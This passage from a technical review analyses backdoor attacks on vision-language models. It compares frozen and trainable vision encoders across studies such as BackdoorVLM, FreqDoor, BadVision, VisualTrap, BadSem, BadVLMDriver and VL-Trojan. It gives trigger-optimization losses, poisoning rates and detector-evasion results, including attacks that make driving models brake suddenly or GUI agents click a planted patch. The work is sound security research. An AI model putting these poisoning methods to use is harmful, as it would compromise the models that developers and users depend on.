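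| Everything, LoRA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 21.1 | 99.9 |

For the refusal goal, training the encoder makes no practical difference, and either the encoder or the language model can learn the backdoor alone. The benchmark's clearest sign that freezing the encoder hinders an attacker comes from the *Mona Lisa* goal. Training the encoder along with the rest of the model raises the ASR from 59.5% to 98.4%, and training only the encoder gives 85.6%.

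The LoRA rows weaken that conclusion. With the encoder frozen, switching from full tuning to LoRA raised the ASR on the *Mona Lisa* goal from 59.5% to 93.6%, so freezing the encoder doesn't limit the ASR to 59.5%. That gain of 34 points is nearly as large as the 39 points from training the encoder. With LoRA, training the encoder adds only six more points. LoRA runs commonly use a higher learning rate than full tuning, which may be the reason, but the benchmark doesn't isolate the cause.

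Training more of the model can also make the results worse. When LoRA updated the whole model, the concept-substitution ASR was 21.1% with the patch and 12.8% without it, so the trigger had little effect on whether the model confused cars with bananas. BadToken, an attack that also trains the whole model with LoRA but uses its own loss function, did no better, at 25.7% with the patch and 20.3% without it.

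Small differences in this table mean little. Its row for the language model and projector describes nominally the same experiment as the patch row in the previous table, but refusal differs by 0.3 points (99.3% against 99.0%), the *Mona Lisa* goal by 5.9 and concept substitution by 6.9. The benchmark doesn't report repeated runs with different random seeds, so these differences are the best available guide to the noise. Noise of that size could account for the four points that the projector seems to add on the extra sentence, but not for a gap of 39 points.

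### Why the effect depends on the goal

A planted refusal is the same sentence every time, so once the model has produced the first few words, it can predict the rest from them. The patch only has to get the model to start the refusal, and a weak but consistent cue can do that.

Replies for the *Mona Lisa* goal vary with the question. In the training examples, the model points out any mismatch between the question and the painting, then either answers based on the painting or describes it. A frozen encoder still supplies features of the real picture, such as a dog on a beach, and the patch affects only a few of the 576 visual tokens. The language model has to let those few tokens override all the others, possibly at several points in the reply.

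Training the encoder makes the trigger easier to learn. The encoder can learn to change the features of the whole image whenever the patch is present, so that they resemble those of the *Mona Lisa*. The projector and language model then describe the painting as they would any other picture. The encoder-only run fits this explanation, because its ASR was still 85.6% even though the language model could not learn anything about the trigger.

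Training the encoder alone works less well when the attacker wants to change one detail of an otherwise correct reply. It gave 41.4% on concept substitution, compared with 64.8% for training the language model and projector, and it also did worse on the extra sentence. *BackdoorVLM* similarly concludes that concept substitution is too fine-grained for changes to the encoder alone.

A language model behind a frozen encoder can still learn the *Mona Lisa* goal. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a trigger word in the instruction produced it on 98.4% of inputs, and the blended image did so on 93.8%. The language model can therefore ignore the real picture if the cue is strong enough. The patch is too weak a cue for this goal under full tuning, though it is strong enough to produce a refusal.

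### The comparison the benchmark doesn't make

All the runs that trained the encoder used a 5% poisoning rate. At that rate the patch already works on refusal with the encoder frozen, so a trained encoder has almost no room to improve on it. At 1%, where the patch fails, there is no run with a trained encoder. For refusal on LLaVA-1.5 under full tuning, the known results are:

| Poisoning rate | Encoder frozen | Encoder trained with the rest |
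|---|---|---|
| About 1% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| About 5% | 99.0% and 99.3% (two runs) | 99.9% |

The missing result for a trained encoder at the lower rate would help explain why the patch failed. If training the encoder raised the ASR to 90%, freezing would be the main reason. If the ASR stayed near zero, the failure would have more to do with the small number of examples, the short training run or the patch's random position, which the benchmark doesn't test separately. ImgTrojan and the blended trigger succeed at 1%, which shows that the patch's features are too faint for a frozen-encoder model to learn from 200 examples, but not that an encoder could learn to amplify them from the same examples.

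### Attackers who control the training

An attacker who runs the tuning has more options than one who only supplies data, even with the encoder frozen. In TrojVLM and VLOOD, the attacker tunes BLIP-2, a vision-language model. Its projector, the Q-Former, is a small transformer that condenses the encoder's features before they reach the language model. According to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, both attacks plant the backdoor by tuning the Q-Former. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, says both can embed a backdoor without access to the model's original training data.

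*FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) lists VLOOD's success rate as 99.9% on the Flickr8k captioning set, 99.8% on COCO and 98.3% on the question-answering set VQAv2. These figures don't refute the bottleneck argument by themselves, because an attacker who controls training chooses the trigger's size, the share of poisoned examples and the loss function, and can use any of them to compensate for a faint signal.

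The same table includes a conventional patch attack on BLIP-2, with an ASR of 99.2% on triggered COCO images and 32.8% on clean ones. An attack can therefore have a near-perfect ASR even when the model hasn't learned to limit the behaviour to triggered images.

FreqDoor is more informative because its training setup is explicit. Prodhan and colleagues freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the projector. Their trigger is a faint pattern across the whole image. To make it, they represent the image as a sum of waves and mix the strengths of some waves with the strengths of the same waves in a second picture. They leave the positions of the waves unchanged, which preserves most of the visible layout. The attacker's text appears inside an otherwise accurate caption or answer, and an extra loss term encourages the model to keep the rest of the meaning intact.

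| Victim model | Flickr8k | COCO | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 98.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8 | 83.6 | 92.4 | 85.9 |
| LLaVA | 98.4 | 54.5 | 79.6 | 89.6 |

These percentages come from training data that was 40% poisoned, eight times the higher rate in *BackdoorVLM*. So they show that a small trainable module can learn an unoptimized trigger through a frozen encoder, but not that it can learn one from a few poisoned examples hidden in someone else's dataset.

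Even with so much poisoned data, the attack on LLaVA worked on little more than half of the COCO images. Prodhan and colleagues suggest that COCO's greater variety makes the trigger harder to learn. The projector may also limit the attack. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use a Q-Former, which can combine weak evidence from across the picture. LLaVA uses a much simpler projection module. If it converts each visual token separately, as LLaVA-1.5's does, only the language model can combine the evidence, and the language model is frozen in this attack.

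FreqDoor also adds to the evidence that a model can learn a trigger that does not stand out in its features. Spectral Signatures detects poisoned examples by finding outliers along the main directions in which a model's internal features vary. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, it scored 0.583 for BLIP-2, 0.485 for InstructBLIP and 0.463 for LLaVA. Beatrix, which examines how features vary together, scored 0.990 for BLIP-2 and 0.810 for InstructBLIP, but only 0.578 for LLaVA. BLIP-2's features therefore contained a strong signal of the poisoning that Spectral Signatures missed.

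Altering an image before it reaches the encoder can easily damage a trigger that the encoder detects only weakly. Blurring the images reduced the ASR on Flickr8k from 98.4% to 8.5% for LLaVA, but only from 99.8% to 75.9% for InstructBLIP. JPEG compression reduced it to between 53% and 64% in all three models.

### Backdoors in the encoder itself

BadVision, the attack in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, avoids the bottleneck by altering the encoder. The attacker publishes a modified copy of a popular encoder, and developers build it into their own models. The attack has two stages:

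1. With the encoder frozen, the attacker computes a faint noise pattern that moves the embedding of any image towards that of a chosen target image.
2. With the pattern fixed, the attacker tunes the encoder to bring triggered embeddings still closer to the target, while keeping clean embeddings near their original values.

BadVision's trigger is optimized, so it isn't a direct counterpart to the noise patch, but its results indicate what a trainable encoder can add. With the encoder unchanged, a comparable noise pattern raised the average cosine similarity to the target from 0.29 to 0.56 for the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5, and made LLaVA-1.5 describe the target on 10% to 53% of images, depending on the dataset. After the encoder was tuned, the similarity was about 0.85 and the ASR was 100% on all five datasets. On EVA, the study's second encoder, the noise alone achieved an ASR of at most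 3%, and the full attack achieved 98% to 99%.

An ordinary trigger can still fail when the encoder is trainable. The study adapted an older attack, BadEncoder, which uses a white square as its trigger and also tunes the encoder. The attack averaged an ASR of only 2.2% on CLIP and badly damaged the encoder's normal performance, but it reached at least 99% on EVA. The study suggests that CLIP, the smaller encoder, lacked the capacity to both learn the backdoor and keep its normal abilities.

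That explanation can't be complete. In *BackdoorVLM*, training only LLaVA-1.5's encoder with a noise patch gave an ASR of 85.6% on the *Mona Lisa* goal and barely changed accuracy on ordinary questions. BadEncoder's training pushes the features directly towards a target, while *BackdoorVLM* adjusts the encoder only as far as the correct reply requires. *BackdoorVLM* also ran BadVision's training method with its own ordinary patch in place of the optimized pattern, and the ASR fell to 52.7%. A trainable encoder helps the attacker, but the training objective and the trigger still matter.

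Freezing a clean encoder protects it from poisoned tuning data, but freezing also preserves a backdoor that is already there. The encoder altered by BadVision again reached an ASR of 100% in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, without any further backdoor training. For comparison, the study adapted ImgTrojan to use a patch and planted that backdoor by tuning the projector and language model. The resulting ASR was 86.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 65.7% in the larger one, which was trained separately. DECREE, a detector for backdoored encoders, flagged both encoders altered by BadEncoder but neither of those altered by BadVision.

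### How long each kind of backdoor lasts

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VisualTrap*, compared backdoors in different parts of a model and then tested whether they survived later training on clean data. They studied agents that operate phones and computers from screenshots. These agents need a model that turns a description like "the search button" into coordinates on the screen. Each poisoned example contains a trigger, a 20-pixel-wide square of random noise at a random position, and gives the trigger's coordinates in place of the correct ones. A successful attack makes the agent click on the trigger.

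This goal requires more information from the features than a refusal does, because the model has to locate the patch as well as detect it. By default, Ye and colleagues poisoned 10% of the screen-location examples, or about 6,550. They trained the language model with the vision part frozen, the vision part with the language model frozen, or the whole model. The table gives the average ASR in per cent.

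| Model | Language model only | Vision part only | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 77.2 | 93.8 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.4 | 95.9 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 87.3 | 94.0 | 95.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 57.6 | 61.8 | 60.1 |

The clean models clicked on the patch at most 3.3% of the time, so these are real backdoors. The first column is further evidence against the idea that a frozen encoder discards small patches, because in the Qwen models enough of the signal survives for the language model to find a 20-pixel square on a screen. LLaVA-NeXT did worse in every condition, but it was also poor at the normal task, locating only about 42% of elements correctly after one epoch.

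Freezing the vision encoder still lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 17 points. Ye and colleagues also varied the strength of the noise, which made little difference when the encoder was trained but mattered more when only the language model was. The bottleneck argument predicts this, because only a trainable encoder can learn to amplify a faint pattern. Neither their paper nor *BackdoorVLM* compares frozen and trained encoders at a poisoning rate as low as 1%.

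The difference grew when the models were used in agents. After clean LoRA tuning on phone and web tasks, the backdoor in the language model of Qwen2-VL-2B worked on 9% to 53% of triggered screens, depending on the task set, while the backdoor in its vision part worked on 74% to 92%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the ranges were 50% to 83% for the language model backdoor and 83% to 99% for the vision backdoor.

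The language-model backdoor was less reliable on unfamiliar screens even before clean tuning, so the tuning caused only part of the gap. Ye and colleagues also used the poisoned models without further training, with GPT-4o planning the steps and the poisoned model choosing where to click. On web pages, the backdoor in Qwen2-VL-2B's language model achieved 37.6%, against 85.5% for the one in its vision part.

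A more direct test of durability retrained the models on clean examples of the original screen-location task. Clean examples equal to 30% of the original data reduced the ASR of the language-model backdoor from 80% to 40%. Even 50% had little effect on the ASR of the vision backdoor.

An attacker who only supplies data can't choose between these outcomes, because the developer decides which parts of the model to train. If the developer freezes the encoder, the backdoor has to form in the projector or language model, where clean training weakened it most in these tests. Whether the vision backdoor persists may also depend on the type of later training. Ye and colleagues assumed that users would lack the resources to retrain the whole model, and they acknowledged that full tuning on clean data might make it forget the trigger.

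## Triggers the encoder already recognizes

An attacker who can't retrain a frozen encoder can look for a trigger that the encoder already represents clearly. Walmer, Sikka and colleagues tried this before models like LLaVA existed, in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021), which they describe as the first study of backdoors in multimodal models. They were also early to state the bottleneck explicitly, writing that a model cannot learn a visual trigger that its fixed image-processing stage never passes on.

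### When the encoder was an object detector

Most visual question answering models of that period relied on a separate network, an object detector, to process the picture. The detector picked out regions that seemed to contain objects and passed on a feature vector for each. Developers kept the detector fixed, and many downloaded features that other researchers had already computed. In Walmer and colleagues' experiments, the detector passed on 36 regions per image.

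At this stage, plain coloured squares often produced no new region, so the patch was lost entirely. When they did produce one, the detector identified it inconsistently, sometimes as a blue sign for a blue square or a lit screen for a magenta one.

Today's CLIP-type encoders have no such filter. The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 outputs a vector for every tile, whatever the tile shows. The 2021 results therefore concern a harsher bottleneck, which could discard a patch from one image and keep it in the next. A frozen CLIP encoder seems mostly to blur the patch instead.

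### Making the detector report an object

Walmer and colleagues called their remedy semantic patch optimization. The attacker picks an object and an attribute, such as "flowers" and "purple", and adjusts the pixels of the patch until the detector reports that combination. In a single line, the objective is

$$\min_{p} \sum_{i=1}^{N_B} \left[ CE(y^i_{obj}, t_{obj}) + \lambda\, CE(y^i_{attr}, t_{attr}) \right], \qquad y = D(M(x, p))$$

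Here x is a training image, M pastes the patch p onto it, and D is the detector, whose parameters stay fixed and which returns N_B regions. For region i, y_obj and y_attr are the detector's predictions of the object and the attribute, and t_obj and t_attr are the labels the attacker chose. The cross-entropy CE is the negative logarithm of the probability the detector gives to the chosen label, so it is close to zero when the detector is confident of that label and grows as the probability falls. The weight λ was 0.1 because the target attribute was easier to achieve than the target object. Walmer and colleagues suggest that attributes depend on simple cues such as colour and texture, while objects depend on larger structures.

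The detector keeps only its 36 highest-scoring regions, so it keeps a patch that it confidently recognizes as an object, such as flowers. Optimized patches often produced several of these high-scoring regions. The label also stays the same across images, so the later modules receive a consistent signal.

Walmer and colleagues also pasted in small photographic crops of the same five object-attribute pairs. These did worse than plain colours, so it isn't enough for the patch to look like the object to a person. The table averages five patches of each style. A successful attack needs both the patch and a trigger word in the question, and the last column gives the ASR for the word alone.

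| Patch style | ASR, patch and word (%) | ASR, word only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Solid colour | 74.39 | 29.07 |
| Photographic crop | 68.66 | 38.84 |
| Optimized | 91.60 | 7.41 |

### Why the question word matters

The backdoored model was supposed to answer "wallet" only if the picture contained the patch and the question began with "consider". Walmer and colleagues altered 1% of the training examples, split equally into three groups. One group had both triggers and the false answer. The other two each had only one trigger and kept the correct answer.

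With the best solid patch, the attack success rate was 78.47%, and the word alone activated the backdoor on 22.69% of questions. With the best optimized patch, these rates were 98.29% and 1.09%.

The word-only figure tests whether the model picks up the patch. The question doesn't pass through the detector, and a backdoor that used only the word worked 100% of the time, so a model that couldn't pick up the patch could still achieve a high ASR by responding to the word. But it would output "wallet" just as often without the patch. The gap between the ASR and the word-only figure is therefore a better measure of the patch's visibility than the ASR itself. That gap is 56 points for the solid patch and 97 for the optimized one.

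The ASR can be misleading when the model is trained without the single-trigger examples. The attack with the solid patch then reached 100%, but the word alone also activated the backdoor on every question. Even when the model was trained with the optimized patch, the word alone activated the backdoor on 98.15% of questions, so a model may ignore a visible patch when an easier cue is available. Later attacks that pair image and text triggers have the same problem. When Walmer and colleagues used only an image trigger, the solid patch had an ASR of 61.21% and the optimized one 97.28%.

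Increasing the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 10% raised the solid patch's ASR from 66.72% to 87.11%, still below the 91.08% that the optimized patch achieved at 0.1%. One would expect this if the detector misses the solid patch in some images, because extra examples can't make up for that. In one published example, the detector placed no region around the patch and the backdoor failed to activate.

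The study also varied size and position separately, which the newer studies of small patches did not. Widening the solid patch from 5% to 20% of the image's shorter side raised its ASR from 64.78% to 89.06%. The optimized patch at 5% did about as well as the solid one at 10%, so optimizing the patch helped about as much as doubling its width. Random placement made almost no difference to the optimized patch, but with the solid patch it lowered ASR to 71.42% and raised activation by the word alone to 36.81%.

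### Results by detector and model

Walmer and colleagues then trained 240 backdoored models, combining four detectors with ten question-answering models at a 1% poisoning rate. The table averages their results over the ten models. Figures in brackets are for activation by the word alone. The detectors are listed in order of size, and X-152++ is a modified version of X-152.

| Detector | Solid patch, ASR (%) | Optimized patch, ASR (%) |
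|---|---|---|
| R-50 | 76.8 (21.8) | 88.2 (10.2) |
| X-101 | 77.3 (20.2) | 94.9 (3.6) |
| X-152 | 80.6 (17.7) | 94.5 (3.6) |
| X-152++ | 74.1 (26.0) | 89.9 (6.2) |

Changing the question-answering model hardly affected the attack success rate (ASR). With a solid patch, the ASR averaged 78.6% for the smallest model (23 million parameters) and 77.2% for the largest (210 million). But the rate at which the trigger word alone activated the backdoor fell from 26.7% to 15.3%. The larger model apparently made better use of the evidence it received, but it couldn't recover patches that the detector had lost. This supports the bottleneck account well because it separates the effect of the fixed detector from the effect of the modules after it.

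The advantage of optimization is somewhat exaggerated, though, because Walmer and colleagues made ten optimized patches for each detector and kept the best three, but chose the solid colours at random. On the smallest model, the ten candidates for X-152++ had ASRs from 70.50% to 93.44%, so the worst did less well than the average solid patch (75.80%). With only three patches of each style per detector, differences of a few points between detectors may also come from the choice of patches.

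### Mismatched pictures and questions

A trigger can also be ordinary content rather than a computed pattern. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents BadSem, an attack whose trigger is a mismatch between the picture and the question. When a user asks what colour tie the dog is wearing and the picture shows a cat, the backdoored model answers "Bomb". The attacker can create the mismatch by changing an object or colour word in the question or by editing the picture.

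This attacker only supplies data and needs no access to the victim's encoder. Zhong and colleagues tuned four models with LoRA on 5,000 clean examples plus the poisoned ones. They say the encoder is usually kept fixed during instruction tuning, but they do not list which modules LoRA changed. The table gives the ASR in per cent on object questions from the VQAv2 dataset, with 100 poisoned examples (2%).

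| Model | White patch, fixed corner | White patch, random position | Blended image | Edited photograph | Edited question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.06 | 99.76 | 88.28 | 98.47 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.39 | 0.15 | 92.56 | 90.26 | 99.11 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.18 | 0.12 | 97.53 | 91.76 | 99.86 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.45 | 84.06 | 98.96 | 88.24 | 99.75 |

Like Liang and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues suggest that the corner patch failed because patched and clean images have similar embeddings, but they did not measure the similarity.

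The comparison also favors BadSem. The patch is an untextured white square 20 pixels wide, which covers about 0.1% of a 640-by-480 photograph. For BadSem, an image-question pair counts as a success if any of several possible mismatches produces the target word. Llama 3.2 Vision did learn the patch well at random positions but not in a fixed corner, the opposite of what one would expect if varying the position made a patch harder to learn.

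BadSem's edited questions reach the language model directly, but the models must have compared them with the visual features rather than relying on the words alone. The words are ordinary, and the object backdoors in the table activated on at most 0.39% of questions that matched their pictures.

Editing software leaves traces in photographs, and Ramos and colleagues found that frozen encoders can retain signs of image processing. A backdoor trained on edited photographs could therefore respond to those traces instead of the mismatch. To check this, Zhong and colleagues took models trained on edited photographs at a 5% poisoning rate and tested them with unedited photographs and altered questions. The object backdoor still worked on 93% to 99.6% of these inputs, so it had learned the mismatch. The colour backdoor was less reliable. In Llama 3.2 Vision, its success rate fell from 94.99% to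 40.24% on GQA, a second question-answering dataset, and editing traces may explain part of its original success.

BadSem supports only part of the bottleneck account. A photograph edited to show a cake has the same kind of features as any other photograph of a cake, and it becomes a trigger only when paired with a question about pizza. The attack works because the language model can already identify what is in the picture from those features. This fits the idea that a backdoor is easy to learn when the later modules can detect its signal, but it doesn't show that triggered images need unusual embeddings. The blended image, whose content is unrelated to the question, did as well as or better than the edited photographs.

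### Objects in the street

Physical objects are a more direct case, because the trigger is entirely in the image. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studies models that recommend a driving action from a camera image. Its attack, BadVLMDriver, makes the model recommend sudden braking or acceleration when the image contains a chosen object (a traffic cone, balloon, football, rose or fire hydrant).

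The attacker in this case trains the model and supplies it to the victim. Ni and colleagues used image-editing software to add the object to 3,000 driving photographs and a language model to rewrite the answers. They paired each altered example with the original photograph and its normal answer. The vision encoder stayed frozen in both LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and MiniGPT-4's language model was also frozen.

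On 1,000 held-out photographs with objects added in the same way, the ASR ranged from 57.8% to 89.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 57.1% to 78.7% for MiniGPT-4. The backdoor activated on at most 3.7% of photographs without the added object. The average ASR was higher for LLaVA-1.5 (74%) than for MiniGPT-4 (67%), which Ni and colleagues attribute to LLaVA-1.5's trainable language model.

The backdoor in LLaVA-1.5 also worked on 65% to 92% of real photographs of cones, footballs and balloons, so it did not depend only on traces left by image editing. These rates are approximate, because the cone and football sets had 25 photographs each and some of the reported percentages, such as 65%, are impossible with exactly 25.

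These results are compatible with the bottleneck account but provide little evidence for or against it. Ni and colleagues did not train a model with a meaningless patch in place of the cone, and their training setup would have made almost any trigger easier to learn. Half of the examples were poisoned, which in the toy model of a linear readout makes the first training step about 25 times as large as it would be at a 1% poisoning rate. Pairing each altered photograph with its original also removes chance differences between the clean and poisoned groups, so the images differ only in the object and any editing traces.

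A recognizable object did not guarantee a precise backdoor either. When Ni and colleagues used one fixed sentence in place of the rewritten answers, the model gave the dangerous advice on 35% to 83% of photographs without the trigger, even though the clean counterparts were still in the training data. They suspect that the model overfitted to the fixed wording. The closest substitute for the missing control is the older comparison by Walmer and colleagues, in which photographic crops of objects did worse than solid colours.

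Natural objects are also useful to attackers because they don't look suspicious. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving via Graffiti and Cross-Lingual Triggers* (2026) argues for graffiti triggers because patches and blended noise look out of place in a street scene. The encoder's prior knowledge may partly explain why such triggers succeed, but the experiments were designed to test physical plausibility.

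There is a little evidence that models use that prior knowledge. In *BEAT* (2025), an attack on agents that act in their surroundings, a backdoor with a vase as its trigger still activated when only part of the vase was visible or when several different-looking vases were present. A backdoor tied to one exact pattern of pixels would not activate after such changes. However, this evidence comes from selected examples rather than a measured success rate.

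Recognizable content also has to be visible enough for the encoder to detect. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), which optimizes triggers for LLaVA to carry readable content, found that visible patches were among the most effective triggers. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, the model's output matched the intended content less closely and the backdoor activated more weakly.

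## Optimizing a trigger to separate and cluster poisoned features

Walmer and colleagues optimized their patch so that an object detector would report a chosen object. A trigger for a CLIP-type encoder doesn't have to resemble anything, because the encoder doesn't filter out patches that look like nothing in particular. The trigger only has to let the later modules tell triggered images from clean ones. Liang and colleagues designed the image trigger of their attack, VL-Trojan, for this purpose. They optimized a patch to move the embeddings of triggered images away from those of clean images (separation) and toward one another (clustering).

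### The two losses

A second network, the trigger generator G, produces the patch. It takes random numbers z as input and outputs a patch δ = G(z), which the attacker pastes onto a photograph. Training adjusts the generator's parameters ξ while the encoder stays fixed. For a batch of N photographs, the separation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\cos\big(E(\hat{x}_i),\,E(x_i)\big) + \cos\big(E(\hat{x}_i),\,T(y_i)\big)\Big]$$

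Here x_i is a clean photograph, x̂_i is the same photograph with the patch, and y_i is its correct caption. E is CLIP's image encoder and T is the text encoder trained alongside it. The cosine similarity cos(a, b) is the dot product of the vectors a and b divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Lowering this loss makes a triggered image less similar to its original and to a correct caption. Liang and colleagues include the caption term so that the patch moves the image away from its original meaning. They don't test the loss without that term.

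The clustering loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\cos\big(E(\hat{x}_i),\,E(\hat{x}_{i+1})\big)$$

The minus sign means that the loss falls as triggered images become more alike. Each triggered image is compared only with the next one in a shuffled batch, which takes N − 1 comparisons, whereas comparing all pairs would take N(N − 1)/2. The generator minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses:

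$$\mathcal{L}_{it} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_1 + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_2$$

where α and β set the weight of each aim. Liang and colleagues call this contrastive optimization, though the formulas are plain sums of similarities. The usual contrastive loss, including the one that trained CLIP, scores each matching pair relative to the mismatched pairs in the batch.

In each training step, the attacker encodes the photographs and calculates how changing the patch's pixels would change the losses. This calculation uses the encoder's parameters without altering them, so the attacker must know them. To save computation, Liang and colleagues trained the generator only on the photographs they planned to poison.

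Neither loss includes any part of the false response, such as the word "banana". The generator only makes the features of triggered images distinctive, and the victim's instruction tuning then links those features to the response.

### The losses on toy vectors

Suppose a batch contains two photographs with clean embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), and their captions have embeddings (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0). These numbers are invented for illustration. All four vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product. The third coordinate, which is zero in all four, represents a direction in which the embeddings of ordinary photographs have no component.

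The table gives the losses for four possible triggers, with α = β = 1. The last column gives the distance between the average triggered embedding and the average clean embedding, which is (0.8, 0, 0).

| Effect of the trigger | Triggered embeddings | L₁ | L₂ | Sum | Distance between averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1.96 | −0.14 | 1.82 | 0 |
| Clustering only | (1, 0, 0) twice | 1.40 | −0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
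| Separation only | (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Both | (0, 0, 1) twice | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.28 |

If the trigger has no effect, each triggered embedding has a similarity of 1 with its original and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 with its caption, so L₁ is 1.96. The two triggered embeddings have a similarity of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 with each other. Dividing by the batch size of 2 and changing the sign gives an L₂ of −0.14.

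The clustering-only trigger moves the embeddings of both photographs to one point between the two clean embeddings, so triggered images can be close together and still lie among the clean ones. The separation-only trigger removes all similarity to the originals but moves the two embeddings in opposite directions.

The last column matters because the first training step of the linear readout described earlier is proportional to the difference between the average embeddings. The separation-only trigger moves each photograph as far from its original as the combined trigger does. But the third coordinates, 1 and −1, cancel in the average, so the first step towards the backdoor is only 62% as large.

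A real generator can't place embeddings freely like this, because it controls only the pixels of a patch and the rest of the photograph still influences the embedding.

### What a trainable encoder does by itself

Poisoned features also separate and cluster when an attacker poisons the encoder's training data without optimizing the trigger. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, trained CLIP models from scratch on 3 million captioned images. They added a trigger to 1,500 of the images and replaced those images' captions with captions about a banana.

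Bansal and colleagues took 500 test photographs and added a blended trigger to a copy of each. In the poisoned model, the triggered copies formed their own cluster. The square of the distance used earlier, 2 − 2cos, averaged 1.62 between a photograph and its triggered copy in this model, compared with 0.4 in a model trained on clean data. These values correspond to average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.80.

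CLIP's ordinary training loss can both separate and cluster the poisoned features. It pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the batch. The poisoned images all have captions about bananas, so training pulls them towards roughly the same place, whatever they show.

A frozen encoder can't be changed in this way, so Liang and colleagues change the pixels instead. They cite the clustering in *CleanCLIP* as the inspiration for their second loss. In a poisoned CLIP model, the encoder itself moves triggered images towards captions about bananas, which gives them a false meaning. VL-Trojan's cluster, however, can form anywhere away from the clean images, and OpenFlamingo's resampler and cross-attention modules then have to learn what it stands for.

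The similarity of 0.80 in the clean model means that an encoder never trained on the blended trigger still responded to it noticeably, which fits that trigger's success in *BackdoorVLM*. Bansal and colleagues measured this similarity with a ResNet-50, an older type of network than the vision transformer in OpenFlamingo, and they give no equivalent figure for a small patch.

A CLIP model trained with a patch as the trigger classified 99.94% of triggered test images as bananas, when only 0.05% of the training pairs contained the patch. A trainable encoder can therefore learn a patch from a tiny share of its training pairs, although this one made 64 passes over the data.

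### Results on OpenFlamingo

Liang and colleagues tuned one version of OpenFlamingo on each of two instruction datasets, both with 116 poisoned examples. One dataset consists of image descriptions, 0.5% of them poisoned. The other consists of tasks in which the model must find differences between two pictures, 0.16% of them poisoned. There, the patch appears in one picture of a pair, and the false response specifies which of the two shows a banana. Both versions then captioned single photographs from COCO and Flickr30K. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

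| Trigger | Descriptions, COCO | Descriptions, Flickr30K | Differences, COCO | Differences, Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 37.30 | 52.80 | 26.80 | 35.90 |
| Blended | 30.72 | 24.50 | 37.18 | 32.00 |
| ISSBA | 10.36 | 12.10 | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| FTrojan | 0.78 | 0.10 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Sinusoidal | 0.88 | 0.20 | 2.32 | 3.40 |
| VL-Trojan | 99.82 | 99.90 | 99.98 | 99.90 |

ISSBA uses steganography to hide a coded pattern in the image, and FTrojan alters some of the image's frequencies. Both changes are faint, like the sinusoidal pattern, and all three triggers did much worse than the patch.

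The headline gain of 62.52 points is the difference between VL-Trojan and the ordinary patch in the first column. On Flickr30K the patch does better and the gain drops to 47.10 points. When the model trains on picture differences, the gain over the best unoptimized trigger is 62.80 points on COCO and 64.00 on Flickr30K.

Of the unoptimized triggers, the patch became less effective and the blended image slightly more effective on both test sets after the task changed. The new task is one possible reason. Another is that the same 116 examples were mixed with about three times as many clean ones.

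VL-Trojan's full attack also adds a short text trigger to the instruction, so the table doesn't measure the patch alone. The text trigger is unnecessary at this poisoning rate, since the optimized patch alone reached an ASR of 99.94% on COCO.

The backdoor did little harm to normal captioning. After training on descriptions, the CIDEr score on clean COCO images was 87.19, compared with 87.17 without an attack. After training on picture differences, it was 104.93, compared with 106.47 without an attack. FTrojan, which hardly worked as an attack, also scored 104.93, so the small drop is poor evidence that making a backdoor effective worsens captioning.

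### Separation does most of the work

Liang and colleagues tested each loss separately, using the 3-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo and the dataset of descriptions. They poisoned 0.25% of the examples, or about 58.

| Trigger | ASR on COCO (%) | ASR on Flickr30K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Patch optimized for clustering | 16.64 | 21.10 |
| Patch optimized for separation | 88.96 | 89.30 |
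| Patch optimized for both | 96.68 | 98.30 |
| Both, with the text trigger | 97.86 | 98.50 |

The patch optimized for clustering is a useful control because the attacker computed it through the same encoder, and on the same photographs, as the patch optimized for separation. Its weak result means that optimizing a patch isn't enough by itself and that the objective matters. Liang and colleagues explain that the triggered images gather together but still overlap heavily with clean ones, as the toy example would suggest.

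Adding clustering to separation raises the ASR by another 7.7 points on COCO and 9.0 on Flickr30K. This effect is much smaller, and some of it could be chance because no repeated runs are reported. The gain appears on both test sets, but this is weak support because both scores come from the same tuned model.

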